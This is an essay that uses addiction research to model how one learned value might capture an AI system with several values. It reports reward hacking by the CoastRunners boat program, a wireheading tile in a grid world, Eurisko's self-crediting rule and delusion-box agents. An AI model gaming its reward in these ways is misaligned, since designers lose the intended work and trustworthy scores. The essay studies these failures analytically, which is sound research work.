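# Addiction and compulsion as a model of one value capturing a composite mind

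## What the comparison claims

A person with an addiction keeps seeking a drug or an activity despite serious harm to their other interests. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety use addiction as a model of how one learned value, or one circuit that tracks reward, might come to dominate a trained system that began with many values.

Guedes, Gonçalves and Cury (2016), in *Psychosis and concurrent impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease*, described a man who had played cards with friends about twice a week since he was 20, without losing much. In his forties he developed Parkinson's disease and began taking pramipexole, which stimulates the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement, motivation and learning. At 52 he switched from cards to slot machines. He played alone, every day and through the night, and within a few months the losses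 were hurting his family. He stopped gambling after his doctors withdrew the pramipexole. Guedes and colleagues credit the withdrawal, but the doctors had also put him on an antipsychotic because he had begun to hear voices, so the effects of the two treatment changes can't be fully separated. Callesen, Hansen and colleagues (2013), in *Dopaminergic and Clinical Correlates of Pathological Gambling in Parkinson’s Disease*, report that up to 8% of Parkinson's patients on drugs of this class gamble pathologically, compared with 0.4–1.6% of the general population.

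On the AI side, The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) describes a program that two researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers wanted the program to finish the course, but they rewarded it for picking up items along the track. It learned to skid in an endless circle collecting items instead of racing.

The boat's program resembles the man at the slot machines, except that it had only one score to raise and no other values for that score to crowd out. The man had a family and friends he played cards with, and the slot machines crowded them out. The comparison is about a system with several dispositions. Suppose training leaves a language model disposed to help its users, tell the truth, respect limits on what it may do, and score well. The claim is that one of these dispositions could strengthen until it determines choices that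 the others used to determine, and that the science of addiction offers some guide to how this would happen and how hard it would be to undo.

### Composite minds and capture

A composite mind's choices come from several partly independent interests or values, with no single ranking of outcomes behind them. The mind is captured when one value determines most of its choices, including choices that other values used to determine.

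Many decision scientists already think of people as composite in roughly this sense. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, describes each person as a collection of decision-making systems that compete to control behaviour, and uses this to explain why addicts keep using a drug while sincerely saying they want to stop. Portenoy et al. (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, reported a similar conflict in a case from pain medicine. A 48-year-old woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and a dial to control it. She came to stimulate herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used on the dial. According to the account quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she at times begged for limits on her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded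 it back.

Strong preferences are common, though, and most of them are harmless. Four signs would suggest capture:

1. The value's strength stops tracking the benefit it brings.
2. It wins against other interests even when its cost rises.
3. Planning and other abilities come to serve it.
4. It persists, or returns, after correction.

The gap between strength and benefit is central to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). The paper separates "wanting", or incentive salience, which is the pull that a cue or goal exerts on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. Some Parkinson's patients take far more of their medicine than prescribed. They "want" it more than other patients do, but they do not like it more.

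Addicts do buy less as the price goes up, but Redish suggests that they differ from other people in how high the price must go before their buying falls steeply. He also points out that persisting despite great expense or hardship does little by itself to show that someone is addicted. People would pay almost anything for oxygen, and they admire the poet Osip Mandelstam for continuing to write after Stalin sent him to the gulag and the gymnast Kerri Strug for vaulting on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics.

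Addicts have to plan in order to raise money, find a seller and strike a deal, often under difficult conditions and with new problems every day. Robinson and Berridge take this as evidence that habit alone cannot explain addiction. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, who compare addicts with AI systems directly, add deception to the skills involved.

How much a compulsion persists after correction varies widely from person to person. Callesen and colleagues followed a 56-year-old Parkinson's patient whose gambling had been out of control for 11 years. Three years later, his total dose was about a fifth of what it had been and his symptoms had eased, but he still gambled four hours a day. He was still taking a small amount of a dopamine-stimulating drug, which may have sustained the urge. The card player's gambling, by contrast, stopped within months of the change in treatment. It overrode his other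 interests while it lasted, but it doesn't seem to have outlasted its cause.

### Addiction and compulsion

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, gives eleven criteria for substance use disorder, which UCSF's *What is Substance Use Disorder* lists in plain words. Four concern control: taking more than intended, failing to cut down, spending a lot of time on the drug, and craving it. Three concern social life: neglecting duties, using despite trouble with friends and family, and giving up activities that once mattered. Two concern risk: using in dangerous situations and using despite damage to health. The last two are tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal. A diagnosis requires at least two criteria within 12 months. Two or three indicate a mild disorder, four or five a moderate one, and six or more a severe one. EBSCO's *DSM criteria for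 substance use disorders* confirms that the manual's latest revision keeps these bands.

Some of these criteria, especially the neglect of duties and the loss of old interests, nearly describe capture. But tolerance and withdrawal can be enough for a mild diagnosis, and neither implies that drug use has displaced anything else in the person's life. The diagnosis therefore covers more than the phenomenon that interests writers on AI. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* comes closer to that phenomenon by reserving the word "addiction" for people with persistent difficulty in regulating their own use. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, is closer still on one point, because one of its three key features of dependence is the increasing priority of the drug over other activities.

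Compulsion, by contrast, means action that persists even when it brings punishment or the person no longer wants it. George, Ahmed and Gilpin (2022) note in *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* that the word "compulsive" does not appear in the DSM or ICD criteria, and they warn against reading compulsion into every case of use despite harm. People with little history of drug use sometimes keep using despite bad consequences. People with Tourette's syndrome or obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose behaviour is compulsive if anything is, can often hold it back for a while when the consequences would be bad.

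Researchers disagree about how far addiction involves compulsion. In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) argue that a concept of compulsion drawn mainly from animal experiments does not fit what clinicians see. Ersche (2024) replies in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that they overlook much that addiction shares with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Robinson and Berridge take a middle position. In their view, an addict may resist an urge many times and still eventually give in, because the urge distorts choice rather than bypassing it.

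### How reward changes a learner

A reward signal is the quantity that changes what a learner will do next, such as dopamine release in a brain or a score in AI training. A learned value is the lasting result of that signal, either a stored estimate of how good a state or action is or, in a system that stores no such estimate, a tendency to favour that state or action.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning (training by reward), shows how the one produces the other. The learner keeps a value for each state, meaning the total reward it expects from that point on. Whenever it moves from one state to the next, it computes a prediction error:

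error = reward + value of the next state − value of the present state

It then shifts the value of the present state by a fraction of the error. Most versions also discount future reward a little, which can be ignored here.

Suppose that a light always comes before a reward of 1, that nothing of value follows, and that the learner corrects its estimate by half of each error. The light starts with a value of 0. The first reward produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the light's value rises to 0.5. The second produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value rises to 0.75, then to 0.875, and on towards 1. At 1 the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and learning stops even though the reward is as large as before. If the reward then fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value drops.

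Redish explains the same thing with a soda machine. If it drops two cans for the price of one, the buyer will be more eager to use it again, and if it takes the money and drops nothing, less eager. If it drops the one can the buyer expected, the buyer learns nothing, even though the drink is just as good.

Dopamine cells behave much like the error in this equation. Wolfram Schultz and his team found that they fire in a burst when a reward comes as a surprise, but not when a cue has already predicted it. Dopamine release therefore appears to carry the error, whereas a training score is the reward itself. A drug that raises dopamine may add to the error directly, which is the idea behind Redish's 2004 model of addiction. A program that finds an easier way to score only gets a larger reward, which its predictions can catch up with. On this account, the boat would keep circling because circling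 earned more reward than racing, and the value of circling would not need to grow without limit.

### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and wireheading

Writers on AI often use "wireheading" to mean several different things. The Next Web, for instance, uses it as another name for reward hacking. Distinguishing these meanings is useful because they correspond to different parts of addiction, if to any.

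Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. The boat's circling is an example. The boat need not have aimed to score, since trial and error could have built a habit of circling that happened to earn points.

Reward-seeking means having reward, or success in training, as a goal. A coding model would be seeking reward if it chose between two finished programs by predicting which the grader would mark higher, and changed its choice when it learned of a new grader. This would be true even if every program it submitted was honest work.

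Wireheading is acting on the source of one's own reward signal rather than on the things the signal was meant to track. *AIXIjs* (2017), a JavaScript demonstration of reinforcement learning, includes a small grid world with one tile where an agent can alter its own sensors. Every later reward then reads as the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>, which is far more than any other reward in the grid.

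None of these amounts to capture. The agent in the grid world had no purpose except reward, so the tile suited it perfectly and displaced no other purpose. Capture can also happen without wireheading. The card player never set out to alter his own reward system, since he was only taking his medicine. A heroin user is a better match for the agent on the tile, and Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, calls drug addicts wireheads.

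### Where the comparison came from

The idea of wireheading goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Robert Heath soon gave psychiatric and epileptic patients buttons that did the same. Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 science fiction story, according to The Next Web. By then the Polish writer Stanisław Lem had likened Olds's rats to people in consumer society.

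Computing has its own example in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules and goals. Eurisko rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. Later, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter what it observes, including its reward, and showed that reinforcement learners would choose to use it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, called this a precise analogy to the original experiment with rats.

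Yampolskiy combined these ideas in his 2014 paper *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. He presents drug use as a classic case of human wireheading, and extends the term to forged money, bought product reviews and cheating in exams, all of which get the reward without the useful work. This broad usage makes wireheading look common, but it also makes the comparison with addiction less clear, since a forger may be fully in control of himself. Yampolskiy is more careful about feeling, and says he knows of no way to make a computer experience pleasure or pain as humans do.

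In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed treating such failures as illnesses. They argue that advanced AI will become too complex for engineers to verify formally, much as brains are, and that researchers should borrow psychiatry's methods by modelling disorders, cataloguing them with diagnostic criteria, and devising treatments that leave an agent's useful skills intact. One treatment would retrain the agent in controlled settings, as behavioural therapy does. Another would adjust its reward signal from outside, by analogy with medication. The candidate disorders include addiction, depression and post-traumatic stress. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments.

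Their broad definition of a disorder includes behaviour that harms the agent's own long-term objectives or harms society. The card player fits the first description, but the boat does not, because circling served its only objective and harmed its designers instead. A system misaligned in this way may be dangerous without having anything like an addiction.

The strongest part of the proposal is the mathematics that machine learning shares with neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning was partly inspired by research on animals, and neuroscientists have since used it to model dopamine and its disorders. But in ordinary temporal-difference learning, a learner learns nothing more from a reward it fully predicts. A theory of addiction based on it has to explain why learning doesn't stop in this way.

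## Formal models of a value that keeps growing

One answer is that drugs add to the prediction error in a way that learning cannot cancel. Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) modeled this with a small change to temporal-difference learning. Redish assumed that bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error, and that cocaine chemically causes such a burst whether or not the user expected the drug. Nicotine and heroin also raise dopamine, though less directly. If he is right, every dose registers as better than expected, no matter how many came before it.

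### A surge that learning cannot cancel

In Redish's model, the error when a learner takes a drug is:

error = the larger of (ordinary error + D) and D

The ordinary error is the reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the present state, as before. D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes. At first the drug is better than the learner expects, so the ordinary error is positive and D adds a little to it. Later the learner expects more than the drug's reward, and the ordinary error turns negative, but the total error cannot fall below D. The learner's expectations therefore catch up with the reward but never with the surge. Redish attributes early drug use to the reward and the later compulsion to the surge.

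The surge can be very small. Redish's simulations used a reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. Suppose the learner corrects its estimate by a tenth of each error, does not discount the future and expects nothing of value after the drug. The first dose produces an error of 1 + 0.025 = 1.025, so the drug's value rises from 0 to 0.1025. The second produces an error of 1 − 0.1025 + 0.025 = 0.9225, and the value rises to about 0.195. The value of an ordinary reward of 1 would be 0.19 by then, which is only slightly lower. The drug's value passes 1 at the 36th dose. From then on the error is 0.025, and each further dose adds 0.0025 to the value.

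If the drug were simply a slightly better reward, worth 1.025, its value would climb to 1.025 and stop. The table compares the learned values.

| Times received | Ordinary reward of 1 | Ordinary reward of 1.025 | Drug: reward of 1, surge of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 1,036 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.502 |

For the first 36 doses, the drug and the slightly better reward have exactly the same value. A thousand doses later, the drug's value is about three and a half times the reward it delivers. An AI program that merely finds a richer source of reward is like the learner with the reward of 1.025. For the value it assigns to that source to keep growing as the drug's does, the program would need something that plays the part of D.

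*Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations* (Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues, 2023) points out a flaw in the formula. Redish wrote that the formula reduces to ordinary learning when D is 0, but it then gives the larger of the ordinary error and 0, so a learner could never be disappointed by food or money either. The 2023 paper, which Redish co-wrote, fixes this by using the ordinary error for everything except drugs. The fix doesn't change the numbers in the table.

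Growth without limit is a more serious problem, and Redish called it "highly unlikely" in the original paper. The brain's adaptations to drugs probably cap their effect. He suggested multiplying every reward and every surge by a factor that shrinks by 1% with each dose. After 100 doses, dopamine would have about 37% of its original effect. In the example above, the surges from all future doses could then add no more than 0.25 to the drug's value. Redish reports that simulations with this factor behaved much like the others, except that all the values stayed finite.

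The fix also changes how the drug comes to dominate, because the factor weakens ordinary rewards too. The gap between the drug's value and theirs can widen while the drug's own value barely grows. Dezfouli, Lucas, Mokri and colleagues (2009) built a related idea into Redish's model. They assumed that long exposure to cocaine makes the brain's reward system less sensitive, and represented this as a rise in the baseline against which the learner judges every reward. Food or company that once satisfied then falls below the baseline. In models like these, one value captures a mind partly because the others weaken.

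### Price, alternatives and a second burst of dopamine

Redish's model predicts that users will become less sensitive to price as their use continues. In his simulations, agents chose both drugs and ordinary rewards less often as he raised the cost of each choice, but the slope for drugs was −0.8, about half as steep as the −1.5 for ordinary rewards. This is because the same cost takes away a smaller share of a larger value. In the worked example, a cost of 0.5 takes away half of a value of 1 but only a seventh of a value of 3.5. The model differs here from the economic theory of rational addiction, in which users knowingly maximise their satisfaction over time. Redish takes that theory to predict that demand for drugs will respond to price about as much as demand for other things.

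Alternatives should lose their appeal in the same way. Redish let simulated agents choose between the drug and a competing reward whose size he varied. Agents that had already made 750 to 1,000 choices needed a larger competing reward to draw them away from the drug than agents that had made 250 to 500. He suggests that this might explain why some treatment programmes succeed by offering patients vouchers for staying off drugs, and why this does not always work. If he is right, vouchers should work best early in an addiction.

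Another prediction is about when dopamine is released. When a cue reliably comes before an ordinary reward, the burst of dopamine moves from the reward to the cue. A drug should produce bursts at both moments, first because the cue predicts something good and then because of the drug's chemistry. Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which rats learned to associate a light and a sound with cocaine. Their dopamine rose sharply at the signal and again at the cocaine. *Disordered gambling*, a review of gambling as an addiction, notes that tests of the idea in humans have given less clear results. Even in rats, the second burst shows that cocaine still releases dopamine when the animal expects it, but not that the animal keeps learning from that dopamine.

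### Tests of blocking

Psychologists have a standard test of whether an animal still learns from a reward it already expects. A rat first learns that a light comes before food. The experimenter then repeatedly presents the light and a tone together before food. When the rat later hears the tone alone, it expects little or nothing. Psychologists call this blocking. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* sets out the usual explanation, in which all the cues present share a single prediction. The light already predicts the food in full, so there is no error left for the rat to learn from when the tone is added.

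Dopamine cells follow the same pattern. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, they do not react when no reward follows a blocked cue, which suggests that the animal was not expecting one. If a reward does follow, they fire as they would for any unexpected reward.

If every dose of a drug produces an error of at least D, the tone should gain value even though the light already predicts the drug. Redish therefore predicted that cocaine would not show blocking.

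*A salience misattribution model for addictive-like behaviors* (Kalhan, Redish and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine cells in rats. The stimulation counteracted blocking, so the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Artificial bursts of dopamine can therefore act as an error signal that drives learning, as Redish proposed. The evidence is mixed on whether drugs produce such a signal.

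Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, ran the test with cocaine and found blocking. A cue that already predicted cocaine reduced what rats learned about a new cue presented alongside it. This contradicts Redish's prediction, but it does not rule out a very small surge. In the worked example, a tone added once the drug's value had passed 1 would gain only 0.0025 per pairing, while a tone presented alone to a new learner would gain about 0.1 from the first pairing. Over a few dozen pairings, so little learning would be hard to distinguish from none. The result counts most clearly against a surge that is large compared with the drug's ordinary reward.

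Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) got a different result with nicotine in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*. They gave 134 male rats either food or nicotine infusions. For 10 daily sessions, some rats received the reward together with a cue, while others received the two separately. In 4 further sessions, all the rats received the reward together with the old cue and a new one. The researchers then measured how readily the rats pressed a lever to turn on each cue. In the food group, rats that had first received the old cue together with the reward pressed less for the new cue. On average, 59% of their presses were on the lever that turned it on, against 69% for the others. The researchers found no significant difference in the nicotine group.

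Redish's model predicts this result, and the food group shows that the procedure could detect blocking. But finding no difference among the nicotine rats is weaker evidence than finding that the new cue gained its full value. The effect in the food group was also modest, so the experiment could have missed a similar effect in the nicotine group. Together, the two studies suggest that any surge that learning doesn't cancel either differs between drugs or is small enough to show up in some experiments and not in others.

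Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested the formula more directly. They trained rats to press two levers for large doses of cocaine, then cut the dose on one of them. Suppose a lever's value is 1 and its reward drops to 0.3. The ordinary error is then −0.7, but under Redish's rule the total error is still D, so the lever's value should rise. The rats instead came to prefer the lever that still gave the full dose. Marks and colleagues concluded that animals correct their expectations of cocaine in the ordinary way. This result is harder to reconcile with the model than the cocaine blocking result, because the rule predicts that the value won't fall, however small D is. A drug might still add something to each error, but the total must be able to go negative when the reward is smaller than expected.

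Dopamine also may not be the whole explanation. Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, points out that mice lacking dopamine can still come to prefer cocaine. Manu also describes experiments in which rats given larger doses of cocaine waited longer between them and kept the level of the drug in their bodies steady. We would not expect a learner that simply valued bigger doses more to slow down. In another experiment, rats sought cocaine more strongly after a period without it. Redish's model cannot explain this, because in it the value of a drug grows only when the learner takes it.

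### When wanting rises without new learning

Robinson and Berridge's theory of incentive sensitization is the main alternative. They propose that repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems overreact to drug cues, so that a syringe or a familiar street corner triggers more "wanting" than before. This can happen even if the user hasn't learned that the drug is better than they thought, and even if they expect to enjoy it less.

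Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put part of this theory into mathematical form. They add a factor called kappa to the value that a learner has already stored:

pull of the cue = kappa × reward + value of what comes next

Here the reward is the one the learner has come to associate with the cue. Kappa stands for the state of the body and brain when the cue appears. When that state matches the state during learning, kappa is 1 and the cue's pull equals its learned value. Hunger, intoxication or a sensitized dopamine system can raise kappa above 1, and a full stomach can lower it below 1.

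Suppose someone has learned a value of 1 for a drug and 1.5 for dinner with friends, with nothing of value afterwards in either case. Ordinarily, kappa for the drug is 1 and they choose dinner. If a drug cue appears while kappa is 2, the drug's pull is 2 and they choose the drug. When kappa returns to 1, they choose dinner again. Their stored values stay the same throughout, whereas in Redish's model they choose the drug because its stored value has grown.

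Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "firewall between motivation and learning" that separates how strongly a cue drives a choice from how good the person expects the outcome to be. Someone could know that a drug will bring little pleasure, judge that it is not worth taking, and still feel a powerful urge when they see it. This fits addicts who sincerely say they want to stop. Redish's model, which keeps a single value for each state, leaves less room for such a conflict, although Redish compares that value to "wanting" rather than "liking".

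The strongest evidence that wanting can change without learning comes from experiments with salt. Rats learned that a cue came before an intensely salty taste, which they disliked. Researchers then deprived them of salt for the first time. The cue became attractive at once, before the rats had tasted salt in this new state and found that they now liked it. A learner that changed its values only through prediction errors would have had to taste the salt first. Multiplying a negative value by kappa could not make it positive, so Zhang and colleagues also give a version that adds the logarithm of kappa to the reward.

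Other experiments separate wanting from liking directly. Researchers measure liking by watching an animal's face, since rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste something sweet. In work that Robinson and Berridge draw on, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain would not seek food and would starve without help, but they still made these faces when they tasted sugar. Mice bred to have extra dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but showed no more sign of enjoying it. Together with the Parkinson's patients who take too much of their medicine without liking it more, these results are good evidence that dopamine has more to do with wanting than with pleasure.

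Incentive sensitization also explains sudden cravings better than Redish's model does. A cue can set off an intense urge in someone who has not used a drug for months, and the urge can fade within the hour, whereas the values in Redish's model change only a little at a time. But Zhang and colleagues mostly take kappa as given. Their equation describes the effects of a high kappa, and they rely on the biological theory to explain why drug use raises it and keeps it high. A multiplier like kappa also does little by itself to explain why someone would ignore the harm a drug does.

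### Learning more from good news than from bad

Kalhan and colleagues' 2023 paper tries to fill these gaps by combining the two models. It keeps Redish's surge and adds a salience factor, which determines how much the learner changes its mind after each error:

new value = old value + learning rate × error × salience

Salience depends partly on the learner's recent errors. If these have mostly been positive, as they would be after a run of drug surges, the learner gives more weight to positive errors and less to negative ones. The relevant part of the formula is 1 + log((error + average error)² + 1). With natural logarithms and an average error of 0.5, an error of +0.5 gets a weight of about 1.69, while an error of −0.5 gets a weight of 1. If the average were 0, both would get about 1.22. Kalhan and colleagues based this on a finding that Parkinson's patients learned more from positive feedback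 than from negative feedback while taking medication that raises dopamine.

Another term makes salience depend on how soon the reward arrives. This leads simulated users to discount delayed drug rewards more steeply, as people with addictions tend to do.

Kalhan and colleagues compared the three models in simulations with a reward of 5 and, where the model included one, a surge of 0.5. Under Redish's rule, the drug's value rose without limit. In their version of Zhang's model, it levelled off, reaching 10 when salience was 2. In their own model, the drug's value rose without limit, and faster with higher salience. For ordinary rewards in that model, higher salience only brought the value to the same plateau sooner. When the agents could choose a competing reward, past drug use made them harder to draw away from the drug under Redish's model and the new one, but not under Zhang's.

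The comparison is somewhat unfair to Zhang and colleagues. Kalhan and colleagues put kappa inside the prediction error, so their simulated agents learn an inflated value for the drug. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that the learned value stays the same and kappa changes only how strongly it motivates behavior. So the criticism that Zhang and colleagues' model treats a drug as a bigger reward applies more to learning with an inflated reward than to the temporary urges they set out to explain.

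The new model's unlimited growth still comes entirely from Redish's surge, because salience only multiplies the error and has no effect when the error is zero. The cocaine experiments that cast doubt on the surge therefore cast doubt on this part of the model too. The uneven weighting of good and bad news does not depend on a surge in the same way, but it makes the learner overvalue a gamble only by a fixed amount. For example, a learner that gave good surprises twice the weight of bad ones would value an even chance of 0 or 2 at about 1.33, although it is worth 1 on average.

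### Addiction without a drug

Gambling poses a problem for any theory that relies on the chemistry of drugs. The man who played slot machines was taking a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors, but most people with gambling problems are not. *Disordered gambling* points out that Redish's original model seems to give drugs a unique power to addict, which is hard to reconcile with gambling, since it appears to involve similar learning processes.

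Redish soon moved to a broader view. In *A unified framework for addiction* (2008), Redish, Jensen and Johnson describe decision-making as the work of several systems, including one that plans, one that runs habits and one that recognises situations. They list ten ways these systems can go wrong. A habit may acquire too high a value, which is roughly the failure in the 2004 model. The planning system may also overvalue an outcome, or a person may misjudge what kind of situation they are in or discount the future too quickly. Different drugs, activities and people probably involve different failures, so two people with the same diagnosis may need different treatment.

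This framework accommodates much more of the evidence, including gambling and the differences between drugs, but it makes fewer sharp predictions. An experiment that shows blocking with cocaine counts against the 2004 model, whereas in the broader framework it may only mean that cocaine works through another of the ten failures.

Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019), in *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, describe another failure, which doesn't require a faulty reward signal. They simulated an agent that combines habits with planning and has limited time and computing power. In a complicated environment, one action brought a large immediate reward followed by many scattered and unpredictable harms. The agent could not explore those harms well enough to learn that the action was a bad choice overall, so it kept choosing that action. Reducing the resources available for planning, as stress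 might do in a person, made this more likely.

### What an artificial learner would need

For Redish's model to apply to an AI system, something would have to add to the system's prediction error after the expected value had been subtracted. A fault in the training code that added a constant to the error whenever the system took a particular action would be a closer match, as would an agent that could alter the error signal. A high score or tampering with the reward would not be enough. A temporal-difference learner on a tile that always gave the maximum reward would learn an enormous value for the tile, but that value would then stop growing.

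A system can develop an overwhelming preference without any of this. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which strengthen a response according to how far its score exceeds a baseline, such as the average. If one approach scores 1.025 and another scores 1, the simplest of these methods will keep strengthening the better approach until the model almost never uses the other, even though the advantage is small. A penalty of 0.05 on the favoured approach would make it the worse of the two, and further training would start to reverse the preference, though slowly, because the model would rarely try the alternative. Under Redish's rule, by contrast, no penalty that arrived with the drug could lower the drug's value.

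Incentive sensitization would require a gain that multiplies the pull of one option at the moment of choice without changing the learned values. A programmer could easily build something like this by doubling one option's score just before the choice. The text in a language model's prompt can already make a disposition stronger or weaker without changing the model's weights. But an addict's sensitivity grows with repeated use and can last for years. A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless it has a memory that persists between them, so a lasting gain would have to build up in that memory or come from further training.

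The account from Ognibene and colleagues has the fewest requirements for an artificial learner. It needs only an attractive action, negative consequences that are hard to trace back to that action, and too little computing power to work them out.

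## Bargaining between present and future interests

The agent that Ognibene and colleagues simulated could not work out what harm its favourite action would do it. Many addicts can foresee the harm a drug will do them, and they take it anyway. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has studied self-control since the 1970s, attributes this to how preferences change as a reward gets closer. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* gives the example of someone like the writer John Cheever, who plans in the morning to get something done that evening, but by the afternoon prefers to drink.

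### Why preferences reverse

Economists usually assume that people discount delayed rewards exponentially, which means taking off the same percentage for each day of delay. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, argues that experiments on people and animals support a hyperbolic curve instead:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can have either 50 units of reward on day 10 or 100 units on day 15. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger is worth 100/16, or about 6.3, so the person plans to wait. The two rewards are equal in value on day 6. On day 8 the smaller is worth 50/3, or about 16.7, and the larger only 100/8, or 12.5, so the person now prefers the smaller one.

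Someone who discounted by 10% a day would value the same rewards at 17.4 and 20.6 on day 0, and at 40.5 and 47.8 on day 8. The larger reward would be worth about 18% more than the smaller one on both days. Ainslie points out in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing* that only exponential discounting guarantees that preferences won't reverse just because time passes.

### A population of interests

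Ainslie (1999) describes the self as a population of processes that survive by obtaining reward. He calls the processes that serve a particular reward an interest, but only if they gain something by blocking a rival. A dieter who likes ice cream has two interests, because the diet succeeds only if the dieter avoids ice cream, and the dieter can eat ice cream only by getting around the diet. A person who likes both chocolate and vanilla ice cream doesn't have a separate interest in each, because someone who wants chocolate now has no reason to prevent a later switch to vanilla.

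This makes a person composite in the sense that their ranking of rewards does not last. At any given moment they have a single ranking, because all rewards compete in one currency.

One way to protect a long-term plan is to stay away from the temptation. Even pigeons can learn to do this. In Ainslie's experiments, many took a longer or harder route to a large food reward to avoid a point where they could choose a smaller, earlier one. People can also change how they think about the choice.

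### How a precedent can restore the larger reward

Suppose the person in the example faces five such pairs of rewards, ten days apart, and believes that whatever they choose this time they will choose every time. On day 8 the five smaller rewards are worth 25.4 in total and the five larger ones 26.3. The smaller reward is still worth more in the first pair, but the larger rewards in the four later pairs together more than make up the difference. Grouping the choices would not change what an exponential discounter chose, because they would already prefer the same option in every pair.

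The margin is small. On day 9 the smaller rewards total 34.2 and the larger ones 28.7, and it would take 17 pairs for waiting to have the higher total. A precedent is therefore most useful when it covers a long series of choices, or when the person can act on it before the temptation is very close.

Ainslie calls a policy of this kind a personal rule, and he thinks much of what people call willpower consists of following such rules. He compares a person's successive choices to moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by cheating once but then loses the other's cooperation. "Bargaining" is a metaphor for how the person estimates the effect of today's choice on their confidence in later ones.

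This has some experimental support. People chose the larger, later reward more often when experimenters pointed out that their present choice might predict their later ones. The effect was stronger when the first choice bound them for the whole series. Pigeons also choose the larger reward more often when the choice is part of a series, which suggests that grouping choices can help even an animal that has no notion of setting a precedent. Ainslie thinks people need something more, because they can always treat today's drink as an exception.

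Heyman (2021), in *Aspiration fuels willpower*, disagrees about where the motivation comes from. He argues that people recover from addiction because they want a better identity and a more comfortable life, and that thinking of their choices in these broad terms drives willpower. The two accounts are hard to separate in practice, because someone who wants to be a non-drinker also has a reason to treat each drink as evidence of whether they are one.

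### How one lapse can break a rule

A rule works only as long as the person believes they will keep it. In the example, waiting is worth 5.1 more than giving in across the four later pairs, but 4.2 less in the present pair. Suppose earlier lapses have convinced the person that if they wait now, they will have only an even chance of waiting each time in future, and that if they give in now, they will have no chance. Waiting now would then gain them only half of the 5.1, about 2.6, and lose them 4.2. The person therefore gives in, even though the rewards and the value of k have not changed, and this lapse leaves them less confident next time.

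This is how Ainslie explains the abstinence violation effect, in which a single drink can end months of sobriety. He cites an experiment in which alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Believing that they had drunk alcohol made them crave it, whereas the alcohol itself did not. This counts against a purely chemical explanation of lost control, but it doesn't show that the craving came from a loss of confidence, since expecting alcohol might also trigger craving the way any other drug cue does.

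People sometimes preserve the rest of a rule by giving up on one kind of situation. A smoker may decide that resisting after meals is hopeless but keep trying at other times. Ainslie calls this a "lapse district", after the areas where Victorian cities tolerated vice they could not suppress. The impulse then reliably controls behaviour, but only in those situations.

A person with a severe addiction has broken every promise they can think of and can't come up with another they would believe. Ainslie compares this to bankruptcy. He thinks it explains why policy-makers overestimate what punishment can do, since they imagine the addict needs only a little more pressure. It also explains Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to stay sober one day at a time, which requires so little trust that the person may be able to start again.

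On this account, addiction does not require a damaged part of the brain. Ainslie accepts that genes and the brain's adaptation to drugs can strengthen temptation, and that these factors might count as a disease. But he argues that they change what the person wants rather than bypass choice. *Intertemporal bargaining in habit* (2017) adds that most addicts quit without therapy, so the changes in their brains cannot have removed their ability to choose.

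### When the rule takes over

Personal rules can also come to dominate a person. Ainslie's examples are anorexia and miserliness. An addict prefers the drug for minutes or days at a time, whereas someone with anorexia may prefer a severe diet for years while still sensing that they will regret it. Ainslie first called such patterns "sellouts" and later "compulsions". His use of "compulsion" is unusual because the person prefers the behaviour for as long as it lasts.

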